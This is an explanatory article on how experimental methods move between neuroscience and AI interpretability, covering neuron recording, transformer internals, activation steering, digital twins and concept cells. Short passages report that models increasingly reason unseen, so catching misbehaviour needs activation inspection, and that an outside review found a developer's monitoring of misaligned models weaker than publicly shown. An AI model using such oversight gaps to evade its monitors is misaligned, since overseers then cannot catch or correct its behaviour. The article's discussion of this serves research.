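# How methods transfer between neuroscience and AI interpretability

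## Brains and AI models as objects of experiment

Neuroscientists study the nervous system, and researchers in the younger field of interpretability try to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Both groups study a very large network of simple connected parts and want to know how the whole network comes to recognise a face or finish a sentence. They also run similar experiments, in which they record the activity of the parts, try to read information out of the recordings, and remove or alter parts to see what changes. Researchers in both fields disagree about how much of the reasoning behind these experiments still applies when it is moved from a brain to an AI model, or back again.

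### How a neuron fires

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that pass electrical signals to one another. A resting neuron pumps ions (charged atoms) across its membrane and lets some leak back, which keeps its inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. Other neurons connect to it at synapses, junctions that often number in the thousands. When one of those neurons is active, it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane. Ions flow through these channels, raising the voltage at an excitatory synapse and holding it down at an inhibitory one.

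A neuron fires when enough excitation arrives within a few milliseconds to raise its voltage to a threshold, about −55 millivolts in a typical cell. Sodium channels open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. The inside of the cell briefly becomes positive. About a millisecond later the sodium channels have shut, and potassium ions flow out, bringing the voltage back down. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre and triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cells.

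A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size. Stronger input usually produces more spikes per second, so experimenters often summarize a neuron's activity as a firing rate, although the exact timing of spikes can also matter. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn. Many psychiatric and neurological drugs also act at synapses.

### How a transformer turns text into activations

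Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a large language model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical object loosely based on the structure of the brain. Its basic part, the artificial neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. It outputs a number and has no voltage or spikes. The weights and the model's other adjustable numbers are its parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next word in many snippets of text, and after each prediction a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers that each part computes, change with every input.

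Modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the ID numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each ID with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream, written x, is the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer has two parts that change x.

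The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the word "bat", x may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention brings in information from that position, and x may lose the animal features.

The second part, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately and consists of many artificial neurons. In the plainest version, neuron i computes its activation as

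aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ is the neuron's list of input weights, the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up", and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector, vᵢ, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe. The feed-forward part as a whole therefore replaces x with

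x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Each later layer does the same to the result of the layer before it. Most models also rescale x before each step, and many use a slightly more complicated formula for aᵢ. After the last layer, the model converts x at the final position into a score zₖ for every token k in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(zₖ) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Software picks the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

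Anyone who has a model's parameters can repeat all of its arithmetic. But Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its architecture, training data and objective alone. This is why people run experiments on models that other people built.

### Observing, decoding and intervening

The simplest experiment is observation, in which researchers present an input and record how a unit responds, whether it is a neuron in a brain or an artificial one. Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that fired strongly to a bar of light at one angle and hardly at all to bars at other angles. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found similar units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some respond to curved lines with a radius of around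 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly activated one of these units, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

Decoding works in the other direction, from activity to what the activity is about. At the COSYNE neuroscience conference in March 2026, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante presented a method for decoding human speech from recordings inside the cortex, meant to work across people (*Poster Session 1*, 2026). In AI models, the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could serve as classifiers without additional training. The neurons they picked generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.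 A good decoder shows that a researcher can read the information from the activity, but not whether the network uses it.

To test whether activity in a brain or an AI model causes a behavior, researchers have to intervene on it. In optogenetics, neuroscientists make chosen neurons sensitive to light so that they can switch them on or off. The best-known AI example is Golden Gate Claude, which the neuroscience blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) mentions. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an activation pattern in their model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the company briefly released a version with that pattern strongly amplified. This version kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, whatever users asked. Researchers can also remove a model component's contribution (ablation), or record activations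 during one prompt and insert them while the model processes another (activation patching), which Quanta Magazine likens to copying and pasting mental states.

In *Trading places*, an essay for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman uses a medical example to show why intervention can settle causal questions that observation cannot. The drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might therefore predict from a patient's headaches that the other symptoms will improve. But if the patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes away and the Parkinson's symptoms should stay as they were. The headache predicted the improvement as long as nobody intervened, but it didn't cause it.

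### Same methods, different mechanisms

The methodological analogy is the claim that neuroscience and AI interpretability can use the same kinds of experiment and inference, whether or not brains and AI models work the same way. It is easily mistaken for the claim that they do work the same way, which is about mechanism. The question of whether methods transfer concerns only the methodological analogy.

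Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked in Claude for activation patterns that matched emotion concepts such as calm, anger and loneliness, and found that turning these patterns up or down changed what the model did. A neuroscientist who finds cells that are active when a mouse is afraid, and then stimulates them, uses much the same method. But the patterns in Claude were not much like an animal's emotion, because they tracked whatever emotion was relevant at the current point in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that the model held an emotional state in persistent activity.

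The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system must cover three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Brains and language models differ at the third level, since brains run on ions and membranes and language models run on computer chips. There is some evidence that biological and artificial networks are similar at the second level, at least in vision. Olah and colleagues noted that neuroscientists believe curve detectors exist in biological networks too, and Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, call the ability of artificial networks to capture biological responses unprecedented. This similarity matters a great deal to a neuroscientist who wants to use an artificial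 network as a hypothesis about the brain, but less to someone checking whether an ablation experiment is sound.

For experimental methods to transfer between brains and AI models, the two must share some properties, though far fewer than a shared mechanism would require, and the properties needed differ by type of experiment. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists should try out their analysis tools on artificial networks, because there is little empirical evidence that the tools quickly find what they are meant to find. She regards these networks as a suitable testing ground partly because they roughly resemble biological ones. If the resemblance is too rough in the respect that matters, a tool could pass the test and still fail on a brain. For example, when researchers remove a part and a behaviour stops,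 they may infer that the part was needed for it, but this can be wrong if the removal also disturbed neighbouring parts. If the behaviour continues, they may wrongly infer that the part played no role, when other parts have taken over its job. Researchers have to check for both problems in each system they study.

### How the fields met

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of biological ones. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as units that carry out logical operations, and later network designers built on the idea. The two fields then developed separately. The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo discusses this history in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The fields reconnected in the 2010s, mostly because neuroscientists wanted models of the brain. An influential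 2016 review by Yamins and DiCarlo described how the lower layers of image networks resemble early stages of sensory processing, while the higher layers resemble brain regions that process more abstract information.

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed treating the artificial network itself as the specimen. They asked what researchers would learn if they took individual neurons and even individual weights seriously, and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections. They used several classic methods of visual neuroscience to gather evidence for curve detectors, and they thanked neuroscientists for "sharing hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work". The vision scientist Brian Wandell, one of those thanked, had pressed the group in 2019 about tuning curves (plots of a unit's response as one property of the input varies) and about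 studying units in families. Olah and colleagues also wanted interpretability to adopt the standards of a natural science, and wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

Neuroscientists were meanwhile adopting practices from machine learning. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, ranks artificial networks by how well they predict neural recordings. Other groups train foundation models, large general-purpose networks, on recordings pooled from many brains. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, pooling helps because the collective activity of a population of neurons follows similar patterns across individuals and often across related tasks. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building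 such models that year. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help to explain it. Gershman describes this as a swap, with neuroscience turning towards prediction and machine learning towards causal explanation.

A swap of methods does not require much conversation. The neuroscientist who wrote *Model reduction as interpretability* noticed near the end of a PhD that the two fields were working on basically the same problem and rarely talked. In March 2026 Chris Olah, by then known as a co-founder of Anthropic, had an unusually good chance to change that, with a keynote at COSYNE, the Computational and Systems Neuroscience conference in Portugal, which draws over a thousand researchers a year. He spoke by video link and asked the organisers not to post the talk, so what follows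 rests on one attendee's notes, in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

Olah began with his fears about AI, from alignment disasters to authoritarian governments, and told the audience that they had "two to three years" to make a difference. He then presented work on what happens inside language models and asked the neuroscientists to help. The attendee doubted that the audience liked the talk. A hostile question drew applause, and mocking memes appeared in the conference chat. The attendee saw nothing exactly wrong with Olah's reasons for wanting neuroscientists, but thought he had misjudged the audience. In the attendee's view, most people drawn to intelligent systems of any kind have left for AI research, and those who remain want to understand animals and brains.

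Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms inside neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so catching misbehaviour increasingly requires inspecting the activations directly.

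### What Olah and Gershman disagree about

In his 2021 note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah wrote that his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's, chiefly because a researcher can record and alter everything in an artificial network. At COSYNE, he said that neuroscientists are well placed to help with interpretability. He argued that if people cannot figure out language models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either.

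Gershman expects the study of AI models to run into the same trouble as the study of brains, because complex systems are hard to understand with the tools neuroscientists commonly use. He writes in The Transmitter that these tools can fail on even modestly complex circuitry (a 2017 study tried them on a microprocessor), and that neuroscientists keep using them largely because they have nothing better. He still values the exchange between the fields, if only because it exposes how limited the tools are.

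## What can be measured and changed in a brain, a drug study and an AI model

How well an experiment works depends partly on how much of the system the researcher can measure and change. Someone who has an AI model's parameters can read every activation and change any of them. A neuroscientist has access to only a small sample of neurons, often for an hour or less, and a drug researcher mostly sees what goes into the body and what the person does afterwards. The table assumes that the researcher has the AI model's parameters, which gives the most access.

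| | Brain | Drug study | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | Mouse: at most about 1 in 70. Human: about 1 in 400 million | No single neurons; scans average over very many cells | All |
| Noise | Electrical noise, movement, the animal's changing state | Differences between people, and between one person's good and bad days | Almost none; rounding can differ slightly between computers |
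| Number of stimuli | Thousands per session | A few tasks or questionnaires per visit | Millions |
| Connection strengths | Mostly unknown | Unknown | All known |
| Precision of intervention | Single chosen neurons in mice, much coarser in people | Every cell the drug reaches that has a matching receptor | Any single number |
| Reversal | Light or current stops at once; damage and learning remain | The body has to clear the drug | Reload the original parameters |
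| Exact repetition | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Copying the subject | Impossible | Impossible | Unlimited |
| Cost | Animals and instruments, or time in an operating theatre | Often millions of dollars for a trial | Computing time, cheap for small models |
| Ethical limits | Animal welfare, patient safety, consent | Patient safety, consent | Few at present |

Repetition and copying matter most for causal claims. The effect of an intervention is the difference between what a subject does with it and what the same subject would have done at the same moment without it. Drug researchers can't observe what a patient who took a drug would have done without it, so they compare averages across groups. Neuroscientists average over many trials for the same reason. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, change one activation in the second run and subtract one result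 from the other. This gives the exact effect for that prompt, but a researcher who generalizes from a few convenient prompts can still be badly wrong about others.

### Recording from mice

Neuroscientists record the most neurons at once with calcium imaging. They make a mouse's neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes how Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory recorded more than one million neurons at once across the mouse cortex while the animals ran on a treadmill or groomed themselves. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* reports that this technique can cover a volume of 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, so the recording covered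 under 2 per cent of them.

Imaging is slow, however. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports recordings of 14,005 neurons through the full depth of the mouse visual cortex, with each pass through the tissue taking 366 milliseconds. Imaging at this speed gives a smoothed trace of each neuron's activity and loses the exact timing of its millisecond-long spikes.

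Neuropixels probes, hair-thin silicon needles with hundreds or thousands of recording sites, pick up individual spikes, but from hundreds of neurons at a time. Larger totals come from pooling recordings. *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species*, a news report from the European Animal Research Association, mentions a map of brain activity during decision-making that covers more than 620,000 neurons from 139 mice, so the neurons were not all recorded at once.

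Recording more neurons can change the conclusion. From smaller recordings, neuroscientists had linked an animal's movements to a few patterns of joint activity, and the rest could look like noise. In the million-neuron recordings, Vaziri's group counted the independent patterns that stood out reliably from noise and found that more than 90 per cent had no connection to the mouse's spontaneous movements or to what it sensed. Vaziri doesn't know what this activity is for, but suggests internal states such as hunger or motivation. In an AI model, researchers can record every unit, so they can at least rule out having missed something by sampling too few.

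### Why human recordings depend on surgery

Recording the spikes of a single human neuron requires opening the skull and placing an electrode very close to the cell. Any electrode that enters the brain does some damage, and bleeding or infection can be dangerous. Scanners outside the head avoid these risks but cannot detect individual spikes, and calcium imaging may require genetic modification. Researchers therefore ask patients who already need brain surgery, for example for epilepsy or a tumour, for permission to record during the operation or hospital stay. The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language* traces the practice back about 70 years, to two neurosurgeons who recorded from one neuron in an awake epilepsy patient.

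In *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026) had to fit their research closely around surgery. They recorded from nine patients, seven of them under general anaesthesia, using a probe long enough to reach deep structures such as the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In some patients, they put the probe into tissue that the surgeon was about to remove. In others, they inserted it along the path planned for a deep brain stimulation electrode, an implant that treats disease with electrical pulses. They limited research time to 30 minutes per operation, including setup, and recorded for 5 to 22 minutes.

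The operating theatre was a poor place to record. To reduce electrical interference, the team unplugged the surgical robot and the cautery tools, ran the anaesthesia pump on batteries and put everyone's phone in airplane mode. Breathing, heartbeats and speech moved the brain relative to the probe, so neurons drifted past the recording sites. A smaller hole in the skull reduced this drift considerably. None of the patients had a complication from the probe.

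The number of neurons recorded varies from one probe insertion to the next. Paulk, Kfir and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale neural recordings with single neuron resolution using Neuropixels probes*, recorded over 200 at once. Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, recorded between 37 and 117 per insertion, and 685 in total from eight patients. The patients were awake and listened to 110 different sentences, ten of which were played ten times, during an 8.3-minute experiment. In the United Kingdom, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, added 30 minutes to operations on six people who needed a shunt to drain fluid from the brain. They raised the yield to 146 neurons as they solved technical problems.

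Longer recordings mostly come from people with paralysis who volunteer for trials of brain-computer interfaces. These trials often use the Utah array, a grid of up to 128 tiny needles that can sometimes record single neurons for years. In all this work, medical need largely determines who takes part and where the electrode goes. Neuroscientists have no comparable recordings of a healthy person's brain processing the same sentence.

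### What drug researchers measure

Drug researchers know the dose exactly. They use blood samples to measure how much of the drug is circulating. This amount can differ greatly between two people on the same dose, because one absorbs the drug better or breaks it down faster. The blood level is only a guide to the level in the brain, since the walls of the brain's blood vessels keep many substances out.

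For some drugs, researchers can measure receptor binding in living people. Receptors are the proteins on a cell to which neurotransmitters, and many drugs, attach. The researchers inject a small amount of a radioactive tracer that attaches to the receptor of interest and map it with a PET scanner. They then repeat the scan after the person has taken the drug. Wherever the drug already sits on the receptors, less tracer can attach. If B₀ is the tracer's binding before the drug and B₁ its binding afterwards, the share of receptors that the drug occupies is

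occupancy = (B₀ − B₁) / B₀.

If binding falls from 3 to 1, occupancy is two thirds. Finally, the researchers measure behaviour using reaction times, symptom scales or the patient's own account.

Drug researchers can see very little of what happens between the receptor and the behaviour. A PET scanner can't resolve details smaller than a few millimetres, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers also have tracers for only some of the receptors that a drug may affect. Most antipsychotic drugs block a dopamine receptor called D2, and patients tend to respond once a drug occupies about two thirds of these receptors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. But some patients with the same occupancy do not improve, and the scan doesn't show why.

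### Olah's advantages, five years later

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists six advantages that interpretability research has over neuroscience, plus a moral one. He worked mainly on image networks such as InceptionV1 when he wrote it. Most interpretability researchers have since moved to large language models, where some of his points hold better than others.

He could record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he liked, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and the neurons would be unchanged when he came back later. This is still true, although storage has become a problem. In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, the residual stream alone produces about 655,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers for a billion tokens of text would fill 1.3 petabytes, so researchers working at that scale save only some of them.

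Olah also had all the connection weights. Neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring may learn which neurons connect without learning how strongly, or even whether a connection excites or inhibits. In 2021 Olah thought a patient researcher could read algorithms directly off the weights. Anyone with a language model's parameters still has every weight, but may not understand what the weights do.

Olah's point about the number of neurons holds less well for newer language models. An image network applies the same small detector at every place in the picture, so researchers need to study each detector only once. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million in the human primary visual cortex, so his group could look at each one. Transformers also reuse their weights at every position in the text, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020,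 already had about 4.7 million neurons in its feed-forward layers, too many to inspect by hand.

Olah highly valued feature visualization, in which a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to a whole head; if only an eye appears, an eye may be enough. Features appear in the image because they raised the neuron's activation, so the technique helps separate the cause of a response from things that often occur alongside it. It suits images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. It is much harder to use on language models, since a token can't be shifted slightly towards another word and still be a token.

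Interventions remain far easier in models than in brains. Olah's examples include a 2020 experiment in which researchers removed features from a game-playing network so that it could no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Neuroscientists have narrowed the gap in precision, at least in mice. In *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) used patterned light to activate between 1 and 16 chosen neurons in awake mice while they imaged hundreds of neighbours. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* reports on a new version of the Neuropixels probe that stimulates with light and records at 960 sites. Neuroscientists still can't observe all the effects of an intervention. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, a few spikes in one neuron can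 recruit thousands of others, many more than they could image. In a model, a researcher can change one activation and measure every later activation that changes as a result.

The last of the six advantages was that everyone could study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and he could recognize the network's neurons by eye when a colleague elsewhere posted pictures of them. A neuroscientist can usually record from an interesting neuron for only hours or weeks, and no other laboratory can record from it at all. Olah's point holds for models that anyone can download, but not for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can change or retire it.

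As for the bonus, Olah was glad not to have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of each experiment. Even in 2021 he wondered whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral concern. By his COSYNE keynote in 2026, that possibility had joined his list of worries about AI, according to the attendee who wrote *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

### Interpretability as an ideal neuroscience

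These advantages make it natural to see interpretability as the neuroscience that brain researchers would have if they could measure and change whatever they wanted. According to the notes to an interview with Olah on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, artificial networks may even be a better way to study how human minds work. The reasons given are that everything inside an artificial network is visible, and that evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, probably often arrive at similar solutions.

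An AI model is easier to study because its internals are visible, but the claim that models and brains solve problems in similar ways is about mechanism and needs separate evidence for each finding.

The COSYNE attendee accepted only Olah's more modest argument, that failure to understand language models would be a bad sign for understanding the brain, since researchers can freeze and reset a model and run far more tests on it than on any mouse. Success with models would be weaker evidence that the brain can be understood. If that success depends on recording every unit and rerunning every prompt, neuroscientists, who can do neither, may not be able to repeat it.

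### Who can open an AI model

Researchers need a model's parameters to get any of the advantages that depend on seeing inside it. If the parameters are public, anyone with enough computing power can record, ablate, patch and steer, and another group can repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private. Their staff can run all of these experiments, as Anthropic's did for Golden Gate Claude, but most outsiders can only send in a prompt and get text back.

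A researcher who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies can still vary the wording of a prompt, run each version a thousand times and count the answers. Psychologists have long studied behaviour in much the same way. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes small effects easier to detect. But none of this gives access to the model's activations, so an outsider cannot check a company's claim that a certain internal pattern causes a certain behaviour.

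Outside reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they see only what the company lets them see. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The October review examined Anthropic's claims about the risk from misaligned models. METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The November review assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal data for it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers cannot check the withheld evidence in either review.

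Neuroscience has a small version of the same problem. The Transmitter notes that researchers outside Neuralink can't access the company's brain implant or the data from it.

### Digital twins

Neuroscientists can gain some of the access that AI researchers have to their models by training an artificial network, called a digital twin, to predict how one animal's neurons respond. They then experiment on the twin. Fatigue doesn't limit these experiments, so researchers can show the twin millions of images.

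Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used digital twins to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex by calcium imaging. They repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how consistently each neuron responded. Overnight, they trained the twins, which are networks that predict every neuron's response from the image and the mouse's eye movements, running speed and pupil width.

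To score the predictions, they used a correlation that allows for noise. A neuron that responds differently each time it sees the same picture puts a ceiling on how well any model can do, so the researchers divided the correlation they obtained by an estimate of the best one possible:

normalized correlation = correlation obtained / highest correlation possible.

Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the networks' median score on photographs not used in training was 0.71, where a perfect model would score 1.

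The researchers then used Olah's InceptionV1 method on the twin. For each neuron, they generated the image that most excited its artificial counterpart. They also generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85 per cent of that peak response in the twin. Many neurons had a receptive field (the patch of the visual scene that a neuron responds to) with two parts. The neuron responded only to a fixed pattern in one part, but to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons may help the mouse find the edges of objects.

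The researchers could hardly have found these images without the twin. They ran more than 41 million pieces of natural images through it, and only 0.006 per cent excited a neuron as strongly as the generated images did. At that rate, a set of 5,100 photographs would contain on average less than one suitable image per neuron.

On the second day, the researchers showed the generated images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. For 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat below the 85 per cent the twin had predicted. Control images that differed from the best image by the same amount, but in random directions, produced much weaker responses. The researchers tested only neurons drawn from those whose generated images varied most.

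Olah had raised the concern in 2021 that an image designed on a stand-in network might contain details that excite the artificial neurons but that the real neuron doesn't need. The recordings from the living mice partly address this, because the images did drive the real neurons. The variety of the images also helps, because a neuron that responds strongly to 20 different images doesn't need any detail that only some of them contain.

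Building a twin requires recordings from the animal, and the time available for recording each animal is limited. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, reduced the time needed by training a shared core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice and fitting only the remaining parts to each new mouse. The new twins passed a median normalized correlation of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings, while twins built from scratch needed more than an hour. The new twins also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although their training had included only natural videos. In one project, researchers later destroyed the brain tissue to map its wiring, but the twin can still be used for experiments.

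In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose analysing digital twins of sensory systems with interpretability methods. For this, it matters whether a twin processes stimuli the way the animal does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines Wang and colleagues' model with three techniques from neuroscience. The model predicted responses reasonably well but processed the stimuli differently from the mouse, which made it only a "partial digital twin". Removing a layer from such a network shows how the network works. But the evidence from living mice concerns their responses to images, and gives no reason to expect that silencing any group of cells in the mouse would have the same effect.

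## Recording what single units respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit does is to present many stimuli and note which ones make it respond. Neuroscientists call the pattern of responses the unit's tuning. The method works only if the stimuli include some that the unit responds to, and a unit that doesn't respond to any of them may still respond strongly to one nobody thought to try.

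### From spots of light to passages of text

In 1958, Hubel and Wiesel nearly missed the line-detecting cells in the cat's visual cortex because they were testing them with small light and dark spots. Spots work well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of research on the cortex, they had been recording from one cell for hours when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint line across the retina, and the cell responded to lines at that angle, not to the dot.

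For *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetized 24 cats, immobilized their eyes and recorded several hundred cells, 45 of which they studied for two to nine hours each. To map a cell's receptive field, they shone a small spot of light on one place after another. The light raised the cell's firing rate in some places and lowered it in others, where the cell often fired a burst of spikes when the light went off. A typical map had a long, narrow strip where light had one of these effects, with areas on either side where it had the opposite effect.

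To see how such a map produces a preference for one angle, suppose a cell's receptive field is a three-by-three grid of squares. Light on each square of the middle column adds 2 to the response, and light on each of the other six squares subtracts 1. A vertical bar on the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal bar across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Light on the whole grid also gives 0, and a spot on the central square gives 2. Hubel and Wiesel saw this pattern in one of their cells, which responded strongly to a vertical slit, weakly to a central spot, and not at all to a horizontal slit or a spot covering the whole field.

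An artificial neuron does the same arithmetic with its inputs and weights. Hubel and Wiesel had to infer something like the weights from the responses, and they couldn't always do it. Some cells gave no clear response to small spots, so the researchers varied the size, shape and angle of the light until the cells responded. Others responded only to movement, sometimes in only one direction.

In a language model, the stimuli are passages of text. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record a neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where the activation was highest. A person or another AI model then uses these top-activating examples to write a description of what the neuron responds to, such as "mentions of ships". This process takes far less time than recording from one biological cell for nine hours.

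But the description of a neuron depends on the text used, much as Hubel and Wiesel's early results depended on the spots they showed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Top-activating examples also show only the peak of a neuron's tuning. A neuron may respond most strongly to ships but moderately to a much wider range of things, and those moderate activations also affect the model's output.

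### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin proposed, half in jest, a "grandmother cell" that responds to one familiar person. Jerzy Konorski independently suggested "gnostic" cells for categories of complex objects. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* explains that both ideas were hard to test until researchers recorded very selective neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory.

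*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known of these recordings. They came from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. In a morning session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The researchers then identified the pictures that at least one unit had responded to. Later that day, they showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, presenting each view six times, for one second each time.

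The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were combined signals from several neurons too close together to separate. They counted a response if it exceeded the unit's average background firing by five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average.

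The researchers then tested whether each of these units responded to the same person or thing across different views. They measured how well the unit's firing separated, for example, the seven pictures of one actress from all the other pictures. They repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of seven pictures and called the unit invariant if its firing separated the real group better than every random group, which was true of 51 units.

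One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit, in a different patient, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. A written name and a photograph share almost no visual features, so the unit can't have been responding to a particular shape. A third recording, which combined the activity of several neurons, showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house.

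Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells, though definitions vary. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) uses a strict definition that requires a unit to respond to exactly one picture and to the matching written name. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching name.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. Neuron 244, in a layer of 2,560 neurons near the model's output, responded to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, an older model, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. Goh and colleagues could test every neuron in the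 layer, whereas Quian Quiroga and colleagues could record only from neurons that happened to be near their electrodes, in half-hour sessions.

Neither study shows that one unit stores one concept. Neuron 244 also responds to ordinary spiders. CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for the television series *Friends*, in which she starred, fires for her. The 2005 pictures did not include Aniston's *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, but when the researchers tested the human Aniston neuron further, it responded to a picture of Kudrow without Aniston.

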